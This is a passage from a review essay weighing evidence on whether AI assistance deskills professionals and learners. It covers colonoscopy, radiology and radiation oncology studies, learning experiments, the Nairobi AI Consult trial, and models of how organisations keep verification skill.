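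Even if the doctors did get worse, they may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it, which describes effort more than ability. Three months is a short time for someone with decades of experience to lose an ability, especially as the doctors still did nearly half of the examinations in the second period without the tool. The researchers cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Both results also fit reduced effort better than lost skill, because they concern how people search when they have help or expect it.

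Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter responding to the study, suggest a more favourable interpretation called skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, they argue, doctors practise that part less and focus on others, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel lining. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. The study did not measure those other parts of the task, so it can't show whether the Polish doctors had improved at them. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

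### Three years in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at a single Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed an AI tool in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. Throughout the study, the endoscopists examined patients both with and without AI. The researchers then matched patients in the two groups by propensity score, which estimates how likely a patient with given characteristics was to be examined with AI. This left 4,712 patients, half of them examined with AI.

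A CUSUM chart, which keeps a running tally of results, tracked how performance changed over time. Endoscopists who had detected adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the tool arrived improved in examinations both with and without AI. Those who had started below 25% improved with AI and stayed about the same without it.

The October 2025 editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes this as the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. It acknowledges that the study took place at one centre and that the research team included developers of the tool. The editorial wrongly attributes the Polish decline especially to less experienced endoscopists, because all 19 were highly experienced.

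The Japanese study's main advantage over the Polish one is that it covered three years, long enough for a slow decline to appear. But doctors can also improve in that time for reasons unrelated to AI. The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used the tool, so such improvement could have hidden some loss of skill.

In February 2026, the journal *Endoscopy* published an exchange of letters about these results. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that the endoscopists had found more large adenomas in the group without AI, and more than twice the rate of cancer. They suggested that the tool may distract doctors by drawing attention to trivial growths. This concerns what happens while the tool is on, so it isn't evidence of deskilling. But it casts doubt on the adenoma detection rate as a measure of skill,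 because a doctor could raise that rate by finding more tiny growths and still miss the dangerous ones.

Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small: 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it. The cancers also averaged about 2 cm across, so doctors would be unlikely to need AI to see them. The team thought it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some way the matching had missed.

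The two groups were the same size, and their counts of high-grade adenomas are close. The reply gives rates of 4.6% and 3.0%, but 79 is only 3.4% of the 2,356 patients examined without AI. The rates are probably shares of all the growths found, in which case a tool that finds many extra small growths will lower the share of dangerous ones without causing doctors to miss any. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss. The reply attributes it to differences between the patients. If that is right, those differences may also have raised the adenoma detection rate without AI, hiding some loss of skill.

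### Taking the tool away in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested for deskilling more directly in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using an AI tool. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies each, and seven were still gaining experience. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 mm or more.

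The experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before they had the tool, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% afterwards. Three of the six did better afterwards than before, and three did worse. The odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The interval excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69 but is still consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%.

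| Study | Examinations without AI that it compared | Result for experienced doctors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues (Poland) | Three months before the tool arrived, and days with the tool off in the three months after | Detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | The patients changed |
| Okumura and colleagues (Japan) | Examinations over three years, while the same doctors also used AI | No decline | Ordinary improvement could hide a loss |
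| Pedersen and colleagues (Norway) | Before doctors had the tool, and after they stopped using it | No clear change (28.3% and 27.2%) | Only six experienced doctors |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be real but temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. A doctor who will have the tool again tomorrow might put less effort into searching today, then search properly again once it has gone for good. But the Norwegian results also fit a small loss of skill that doctors quickly recover with practice. The experienced doctors performed an average of 174 examinations each in the last phase, so a poor start might not show in their overall results.

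There are two other reasons why the Norwegian study might have missed a loss of skill. The tool did not improve the experienced doctors' results while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much. The study also didn't count polyps smaller than 5 mm, which are the ones AI helps doctors most in finding.

### A year in radiation oncology

Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, asked radiation oncology staff how an AI tool was changing their work. In this field, specialists called dosimetrists design treatment plans that deliver enough radiation to the tumour while sparing healthy tissue. A North American hospital system had adopted a commercial AI tool that drafts these plans. The researchers followed its first year of routine use through 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud while working. The 42 participants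 were oncologists, physicists, dosimetrists and administrators.

Planning became 15% faster and the plans were slightly better, so the tool was a success by the hospital's usual measures. But a dosimetrist who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. One senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. In an informal exercise, the researchers had a couple of dosimetrists make a plan without AI, which they managed, but more slowly than they used to.

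Ehsan and colleagues use the term "asymptomatic effects" for changes in behaviour, such as trying fewer alternatives, that standard performance measures miss and that don't immediately alarm anyone. "Chronic harms" are lasting losses that accumulate over time, such as slower manual planning or less confidence in one's own judgement. An asymptomatic effect may be harmless. If the AI's first plan is as good as the best of four handmade ones, stopping early just saves time. The researchers believe that asymptomatic effects develop into chronic harms, but their study doesn't show that trying fewer alternatives made the dosimetrists slower.

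Interviews are good for discovering changes that nobody had thought to measure, and they can show when people rely on a tool. One senior oncologist, for example, ignored the AI's plan when a patient had unusual anatomy. But interviews can't measure how much skill people lost. The researchers had no timed tests of manual planning from before the tool arrived, so the evidence that people slowed down comes from their memories of how fast they used to be. The study also had no comparison hospital without the tool.

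The participants may also have influenced each other. In one workshop, one participant's remark about losing their instincts led others to describe near-misses they had never connected with a loss of skill. They may have been recognising a real problem, or reinterpreting ordinary mistakes to fit a new worry. Partway through the year, the researchers also added a feature that showed which colleagues had made earlier decisions and why, to discourage staff from relying on the AI too much. This could have reduced the harm. People who have lost a skill do not always notice, so interviews can underestimate the loss as well as exaggerate it.

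### Pilots and accountants

Pilots have used automation much longer than doctors have used AI. According to Margondai and colleagues, Casner and colleagues (2014) found that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their cognitive skills, such as keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. This agrees with the meta-analytic finding that cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones.

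Manual skills can suffer too. The Polish researchers, in their reply printed with the letter by van de Sande and colleagues, cite Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the needles* (2016) as evidence that too much automation has reduced pilots' manual skills. Krakauer reports that airline pilots' skill at flying by hand depends far more on recent practice than on total experience. These findings are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, because a skill can fade slowly and still need practice. They also suggest that a long career offers less protection than the research on overlearning implies.

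However, the link between recent practice and skill is a correlation, and pilots who are good at flying by hand may choose to do it more often. Cause and effect could also run both ways. Krakauer describes a vicious circle in which pilots who rarely fly by hand lose confidence, so they prefer to use the automation and get even less practice.

Accountants provide a clearer example of a lost skill. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated, non-AI accounting system for more than a decade. When they lost access to the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Reduced effort is a less likely explanation here than in Poland, because the accountants no longer knew what to do. But this was one group, and the software seems to have done those tasks for them, while a colonoscopy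 tool only marks things on a screen the doctor is already watching.

### How strong is the evidence?

Strong evidence shows that people lose skills they stop using, so it is reasonable to expect professionals to lose a skill when software takes over a task completely for years, as the accountants' experience suggests. The evidence that experienced doctors lose skill by using AI as an assistant is much weaker. Only the Polish study measured a decline, and changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort could explain it. The Japanese and Norwegian results make a large and lasting loss less likely under the conditions studied, but they don't rule out a smaller one. For example, the Norwegian results are compatible with a fall from 28% to 23% in the share of patients in whom doctors found a polyp of 5 mm or more.

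Studies of general technology use and surveys of doctors' fears are weak evidence on whether experienced professionals lose skill. Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of over 400,000 older adults in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. But someone can avoid dementia and still get worse at finding adenomas, and people in good mental health may be more likely to use technology. Lenharo reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI, but their worry doesn't show that they are losing skills.

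None of the three colonoscopy studies followed doctors who used AI for every examination over several years, and this is the biggest gap in the evidence. The doctors in Poland and Japan regularly worked without the tool, which gave them practice that should preserve their skill. The experienced doctors in Norway stopped using it within months. If a hospital leaves its tool on all the time, its doctors get no practice without it, so these results offer that hospital limited reassurance.

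## Do learners who use AI fail to gain skill?

Suppose a new radiologist joins the invented clinic after the program arrives. Without the program's help, she finds 50 of every 100 cancers on her first day and 65 after two years. Had she trained without the program, she would have reached 75. This lost improvement is called upskilling inhibition. Testing her before and after those two years would show a gain of 15 and give nobody a reason to worry. The Polish endoscopists' decline showed up against their own earlier detection rate, but she never reached 75, so researchers need to compare her with similar learners who train without the tool.

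Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, made this comparison with logic puzzles. Their 124 participants used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone at first, then for 20 minutes in which some could buy help, and finally alone again. Each purchase revealed the correct position of one object. The researchers randomly assigned each participant cheap help, expensive help or none.

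All three groups improved. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. A before-and-after test of the cheap-help group alone would have looked like a success, though that group gained about a third less than the group without help. The evidence for this difference is weak, since it passes only a lenient statistical test. The difference is also one of speed, since the groups were equally accurate in the final phase, but people who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 for those who had never had any help.

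Wu and colleagues also used performance in the middle phase to predict unaided performance in the last one. Their predictions were about 6% too high for people who had bought help and slightly too low for everyone else. A supervisor who judges a trainee by her assisted work could overestimate her unaided skill in the same way. But participants chose whether to buy help, and 33 of the 82 who could buy it never did, so the buyers may have been slower learners anyway.

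### Fractions and a disappearing chatbot

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran the largest set of experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments of about 13 to 15 minutes each.

In the first experiment, 354 adults worked through 15 fraction problems. About half had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the model the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning. The AI group solved 57% of the last three problems, and the control group solved 74%.

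Much of that gap may come from how the researchers excluded participants. To screen out people who couldn't do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers, so the rule removed weak participants mainly from the control group. Together with a simple attention check, it removed 43 of the 163 controls and only six of the 191 people with AI.

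Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second experiment, which had 667 participants. They gave everyone three easy problems before the AI appeared and excluded those who solved none of them. This and the attention check removed 41 people from each group. They also gave the controls a sidebar of worked examples, which disappeared when the chatbot did, so that both groups had to adjust to a change. The AI group then solved 71% of the final problems and the controls 77%, and this six-point gap is a better estimate of the effect than 17 points. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% for the AI group and 89% for the controls.

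The paper's title also mentions persistence, which the researchers measured by how often people skipped a problem. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20% of the final problems and the controls skipped 11%. In the second, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). In the reading experiment, the AI group skipped 8% and the controls 1%, a significant difference. So there is less evidence that AI makes people give up than that it lowers their scores.

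The two claims also overlap, because a skipped problem counted as a wrong answer. Of the problems people attempted in the second experiment, the AI group solved about 79% and the controls about 83%. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, and some people who had just copied 11 answers may not have felt like working out three more. Most adults were taught fractions years ago at school, so the AI group's lower scores may reflect less effort or less recent practice more than a failure to learn something new.

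### Who asks for answers?

After the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the chatbot to get answers, 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they hadn't used it. The people who asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the controls.

The researchers didn't assign people to ask for answers or hints, and people who want the answer may differ from people who want a hint. The results therefore don't establish that asking for answers does the damage or that asking for hints is safe. The best reason for caution is the group that ignored the chatbot, which solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the controls. Most of them never sent the chatbot a message, so it can't have taught them anything. They were probably more able or more willing to work, and the people who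 asked for answers may have been less so.

Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups on the three easy problems at the start. That makes a large difference in basic ability less likely, but scores on so few easy problems are weak evidence of who will keep trying when the problems get hard.

### Programmers learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people who were learning a new tool. They recruited 52 programmers, mostly freelance or professional software developers, who had never used Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, and half had a chatbot that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

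According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap in the paper is 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. Either way, the difference is large for half an hour's work and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The AI group finished slightly sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the chatbot.

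The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. If they are right, the tool removed the experience that would have taught people to notice its mistakes.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they used the chatbot. Twelve people had it write or repair most of their code, and their three groups averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. Another 12 asked it for explanations, sometimes along with code, and their groups averaged between 65% and 86%, though the group that averaged 86% had only two people. The programmers chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

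### Randomising the kind of help

A school trial avoids that weakness. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand students one of two chatbots or no chatbot. GPT Base behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor gave hints instead of answers and drew on input from teachers. The trial ran over four 90-minute maths sessions at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

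During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with only books and notes, but they scored 17% lower in the exam that followed, which they took without AI. These differences are relative, so if the control group had averaged 50 marks, 17% lower would be 41.5. Students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher than the control group in practice and about the same in the exam, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

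So the design of the tool can cause or prevent most of the loss. The trial doesn't isolate the effect of the hints, though, because GPT Tutor also had the teachers' input. Avoiding a loss is also a modest result, given that GPT Tutor's students did more than twice as well in practice. A school that judged the tutor by those scores would have expected a big improvement in the exam and found none.

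Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found six experiments that randomised how learners use AI, including the Turkish trial. The experiments' methods ranged from a tutor that withholds answers to a rule that students must take notes. In four of the six, steering people away from having the AI do the work raised their later test scores, mostly by 0.13 to 0.22 standard deviations. In the other two it didn't. One of these gave students written guidance, which made them paste fewer questions into the chatbot but didn't improve their exam results.

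### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes also ran their own experiment, which instead suggests that AI can help people learn. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use ordinary ChatGPT, with no special tutoring instructions. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the students who had been allowed AI scored about 7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. Some students broke the rules during this test, which may account for about a fifth of the gain. On a test a week later, when nobody broke the rules, the gap was about 4 points and could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.068).

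Contractor and Reyes found a similar result when they pooled 14 other studies in which students learned with AI and took a test without it. The average gain was 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). However, many of the tools in this literature were built to teach. For example, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) found in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* that hints written by ChatGPT helped people learn maths better than no help. That is good evidence for hints, but little evidence about a chatbot that will do the whole problem on request.

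Differences in instructions and rewards may explain much of why ordinary ChatGPT helped these undergraduates but set back the programmers. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid everyone the same. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly by performance. Only about six students, or 9% of those who used ChatGPT, had it simply do the work. Their essays were much better than the control group's at first, but the advantage was gone a week later, when they wrote without AI.

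The undergraduates also had no other use for any time AI saved them. Both groups spent nearly the full 35 minutes on the task, and those with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. At home, a student might use ChatGPT to finish in ten minutes and go out. Contractor and Reyes therefore say their result doesn't imply that wider use of AI will raise learning overall. They cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which using AI lowered exam scores mainly for those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but spent as long on their homework as their classmates scored just as well.

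Most workplaces are more like the experiment with programmers than the one with undergraduates. Employers pay junior staff to get work done, so a trainee who spends an extra hour understanding a problem the software has already solved will look slow.

### From minutes to careers

This evidence doesn't show what happens over a career. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the AI away, so they don't know whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. A small effect could build up if a trainee skips the hard part of every case for five years. It could also fade, because people have thousands of chances over a career to learn what they missed, and they may get better at using the tool.

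Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month as they discussed with a chatbot whether news items were real. When participants judged new items alone after these conversations, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start. But their accuracy before each conversation did not change significantly. A lasting loss of skill should have lowered both measures, so tiredness or a temporary reliance on the chatbot seems a better explanation.

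The longest record comes from competitive programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest website, from 2018 to 2025. For most users, stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill, but there was no such link among those who had made the rosters of two elite competitions. The paper's explanation is that these competitions select people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. The findings agree with those of the short experiments and cover years, but some people may have turned to AI because they were already improving slowly. Codeforces also doesn't prevent people from using AI in its contests, so its scores don't reliably measure what they can do alone.

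The evidence from workplaces is mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see why a draft was good. If so, less experienced workers, who most need to learn from such tools, are the least able to, but one study of one profession is weak evidence.

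### Trainee doctors

Medical educators use the term "never-skilling" for the worry that doctors who train with AI will never acquire a skill that earlier doctors had. Liu and colleagues cite an article on it by Ke and colleagues (2026). There are far fewer direct measurements of never-skilling than warnings about it.

The clearest results concern AI that teaches. *Generative AI for Personalized Learning Platforms in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery Education*, a review of training in ear, nose and throat medicine, describes a study of an AI system that adjusted its teaching to each trainee's level. These trainees gained more medical knowledge than those taught traditionally. But trainees have to think for themselves when a system sets them questions, and they do less of that when a program marks suspicious spots on a scan for them. A knowledge test also can't show whether they would have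 found the spots themselves.

The review mentions another program that made junior doctors more confident, but confidence is even weaker evidence. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI in the Turkish trial overestimated how much they had learned.

For the marking kind of program, the Japanese colonoscopy study is the closest we have to evidence. Endoscopists who started with low detection rates improved only in examinations with AI. Upskilling inhibition could explain this pattern, but it's also possible that these doctors wouldn't have improved much on their own anyway. Because the study had no comparison group, we can't tell which explanation is right.

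## Does lost skill matter if people do better with the tool?

After two years with the program, the radiologists in the invented clinic find 92 of every 100 cancers, compared with 80 before they had it. Suppose a test with the program switched off shows they would now find only 70. A woman having a scan today has little reason to mind this loss of skill, because the program is on and she wants the clinic to find any cancer she has, with or without its help.

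Surgeons have already given up some skill for a better method. They used to remove gallbladders through a long cut in the abdomen. Now they remove most of them through a few small cuts, using a camera, and patients recover faster. Younger surgeons have done few open operations and are probably worse at them than their teachers were, but hardly anyone would go back to the long cut to keep surgeons in practice.

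Benefits can be as diffuse as harms. For every 100 cancer patients, the clinic's program leaves four worse off and sixteen better off, and none of the twenty can tell. Anyone who counts the hidden losses has to count the hidden gains too, and the gains may be larger.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence of such gains in breast screening comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI, whose main result Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Europe. With AI, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk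 ones. This reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

Screening found cancer in 338 women in the AI group and 262 in the control group, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). That is 29% more, in groups of almost the same size. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so they didn't find the extra cancers simply by recalling more people.

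Finding more cancers is not always better, because some grow too slowly ever to do harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the control group's (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it did, though the upper end of the confidence interval comes close to that limit. It did not show that AI lowers the rate, because a gap of 11 cancers could easily be chance (p = 0.41), although ecancer and Lund University both present the 12% difference as a reduction.

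The trial's difference in sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, looks more impressive, at 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Finding more cancers at screening raises this figure even if it prevents no interval cancers. The AI group had 420 known cancers and the control group had only 355. Two large groups formed at random should have had about the same number, so women in the control group probably had dozens of cancers that nobody had yet found. Some will appear at the next screening, and some might never have caused trouble, though finding them sooner may well help.

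Even interpreted cautiously, MASAI supports the net-benefit argument. Radiologists using the software did far less reading and found more cancers, with at most 18% more interval cancers and perhaps fewer. The trial did not test how well they read scans without the software afterwards. They were also moderately to highly experienced, as ecancer notes, so the result may not apply to people who learned to read scans with the software always on.

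### Red alerts in Nairobi

AI may help more where care is worse to begin with. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. AI Consult, a tool that runs on GPT-4o, reviews the clinician's notes at each stage of a visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate problem, and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice.

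The researchers randomly gave the tool to about half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the rest, the software ran silently, recording the alerts it would have shown. The researchers randomly sampled 5,666 of the nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025, and 108 outside physicians rated the notes without knowing about the tool.

After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Because errors were common, these effects are large, with about one diagnostic error prevented in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Together, these figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

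Care may have improved less than the physicians' ratings suggest. They rated written notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, so some of the gain may be in documentation. Errors in taking the patient's history, which depend heavily on what the clinician writes down, fell the most (32%). Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained an error. Patients reported little difference when called about eight days after the visit. Of those treated by clinicians with the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (p = 0.23), but only about 40% of patients answered the call. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

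The clinicians may even have gained skill. Among those with the tool, the share of visits in which the first alert was red for at least one part of the visit fell from 45% at the start to 35% by the end. Among clinicians whose alerts were hidden, it stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues conclude that the clinicians with the tool had learned to avoid mistakes before it pointed them out. They may also have learned to write notes that GPT-4o was less likely to flag, since GPT-4o produced the alerts. But a gain in skill is plausible because AI Consult gives feedback on work the clinician has already done, which makes it more like the school chatbot that gave hints than the one that gave answers.

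### Twelve safety reports

During the study, Penda's staff filed 12 patient-safety reports, five about patients whose clinicians didn't have the tool and seven about patients whose clinicians did. One patient died in each group. Penda's reviewers found no case in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm.

In three of the five reports from the group without the tool, the software had silently raised red alerts that might have prevented the lapse. One of these three patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. In three of the seven reports from the group with the tool, the clinician missed its alerts or didn't act on them. One of these patients, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, died. The software had recommended oxygen, but this was early in the study, when red alerts didn't appear reliably, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether the clinician had seen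 them.

In three more reports from the group with AI Consult, the tool failed to suggest a safer course. In one of these, a patient in the first three months of pregnancy received a medicine that is unsafe at that stage. In the other three reports, two of them from the group without the tool, there was too little information for AI Consult to have helped.

These reports are reassuring about bad advice but give little evidence of whether people check less. The reviewers concluded that the tool had not changed the course of the three visits in which it missed the problem. That is hard to know, because a clinician who gets no warning about a prescription may skip a check she would otherwise have made, and the record would look the same either way. Twelve reports are also far too few to compare the two groups, and staff can only report harm they notice.

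### When people must take over

Both studies measured what happens while the tool is available, but the case for worrying about lost skill concerns what happens when people have to work without it. Bainbridge (1983) made this case in *Ironies of Automation* about industrial plants, where computers had taken over routine control and human operators stood by for emergencies.

An operator who only watches gets no practice. An expert who has spent years monitoring an automated process may have become a novice again, and when she takes over she may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. She takes over when the automatic system can't cope, which probably means something unusual is wrong, so she needs to be more skilled than average. She also doesn't know the current state of the plant well. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30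 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Surgeons also still need to know how to do open surgery. When bleeding or scar tissue makes a keyhole operation too dangerous, they have to switch to a long cut. Younger surgeons do open operations rarely, and often on the hardest patients.

Bainbridge also warned that the first generation of automated plants relied on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would not have those skills. The same could be true of MASAI, whose experienced radiologists learned to read scans without AI. The most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators rarely have to step in. At one automated plant, operators would switch the process to manual at night unless managers were present, apparently to keep up their skills.

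### A model of neglected practice

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, built an economic model to work out how much skill an organisation should keep, which Bainbridge's argument leaves open. Verification capacity is people's ability to detect a specified error without the automated checker. In the model, this ability fades unless the organisation pays for practice or training, and the organisation chooses the spending that minimises the combined cost of upkeep and missed errors.

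The model measures evidence by the square of d′, because evidence from independent sources then simply adds up:

d′² = 0.25 + human skill + checker

The strongest checker in Gan and Gan's illustration contributes 16, and the human skill left in an organisation that has used it for a long time contributes only 0.48. Adding 0.25 for what people can detect without special training gives 16.73, so d′, the square root of the total, is 4.09. With false alarms fixed at 5%, the share of errors detected is the area under the standard normal curve below d′ − 1.64, which here is 99.3%. When the checker fails, the total falls to 0.73 and d′ to 0.85, and the organisation detects only 21.5% of errors.

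| Checker | What it adds to d′² | Human skill kept | Detection with checker | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker lets its staff lose skill because skill adds so little most of the time. One more unit of skill would raise detection from 99.3% to 99.5% while the checker works, and from 21.5% to about 37% during a failure. But a failure follows only 3% of working periods in the illustration, so the extra unit isn't worth adding. The organisation expects this loss and accepts it, so the loss in the model doesn't come from carelessness or short-sightedness.

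All of these figures are simulated. Gan and Gan chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from any workplace. They assumed, for example, that skill fades by 15% per period and that a failed checker provides no information. Their central assumption is that people and the checker supply separate evidence about the same errors, so that one can replace the other. If people mostly catch what the checker can't, a better checker need not make their skill less valuable. The results also depend heavily on the fixed false-alarm rate. If the organisation with the strong checker accepted 20% false alarms during a failure rather than 5%, it would detect 50.6% of errors at the start instead of 21.5%.

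The simulation also gives a reason to accept the loss of skill. Over a long run of working and failed periods, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors and the one with the weak checker misses 15.0%. During failures, the organisation with the strong checker does worse, missing 41.3% against 23.0%. Someone who wants the fewest missed errors overall should still choose the strong checker. That choice becomes worse if errors are more frequent or more harmful during failures, as could happen if a software update disabled the checker and introduced new errors at the same time.

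How much skill an organisation keeps also depends on its share of the losses from its errors. The organisations in the table bear the full loss from every error they miss. If the one with the medium checker bore only 30% of the loss, it would keep less skill, and its detection at the start of a failure would be 23% instead of 50%. In practice, organisations are likely to bear only part of the loss when harm is diffuse, because it is hard to hold anyone liable for it.

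### Why retraining comes too late

An organisation might plan to retrain people once the tool fails. Gan and Gan show with a simple example why this isn't enough. Suppose that staff need a skill level of 1 to do the job safely without the tool, that they lose 10% of their skill each period, and that new training takes four periods to have any effect. If they start at exactly 1, they are good enough for the first decision. By the next three, they have fallen to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729. To still have 1 at the fourth decision, they need a starting level of

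1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

On the day the tool fails, they therefore need 37% more skill than the job requires. If training took eight periods, they would need 1 / 0.9⁷, or about 2.1 times the requirement. The reserve can be smaller if trainees are already close to qualifying. It can also be smaller if working by hand during the failure restores people's skill, as seems likely in many jobs. The Norwegian endoscopists, for example, got daily practice as soon as they gave up AI.

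### Practice rules for pilots and reactor operators

Some industries require practice by law. Gan and Gan report that an American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. The operator of a nuclear power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence, according to the eCFR. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning. Reactor operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

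The yearly test and the emergency practice are the most relevant parts of these rules because they exercise the skills an operator needs when something goes wrong. Counting shifts is less useful, since an operator can work seven shifts in a quarter and spend all of them watching a system that runs itself.

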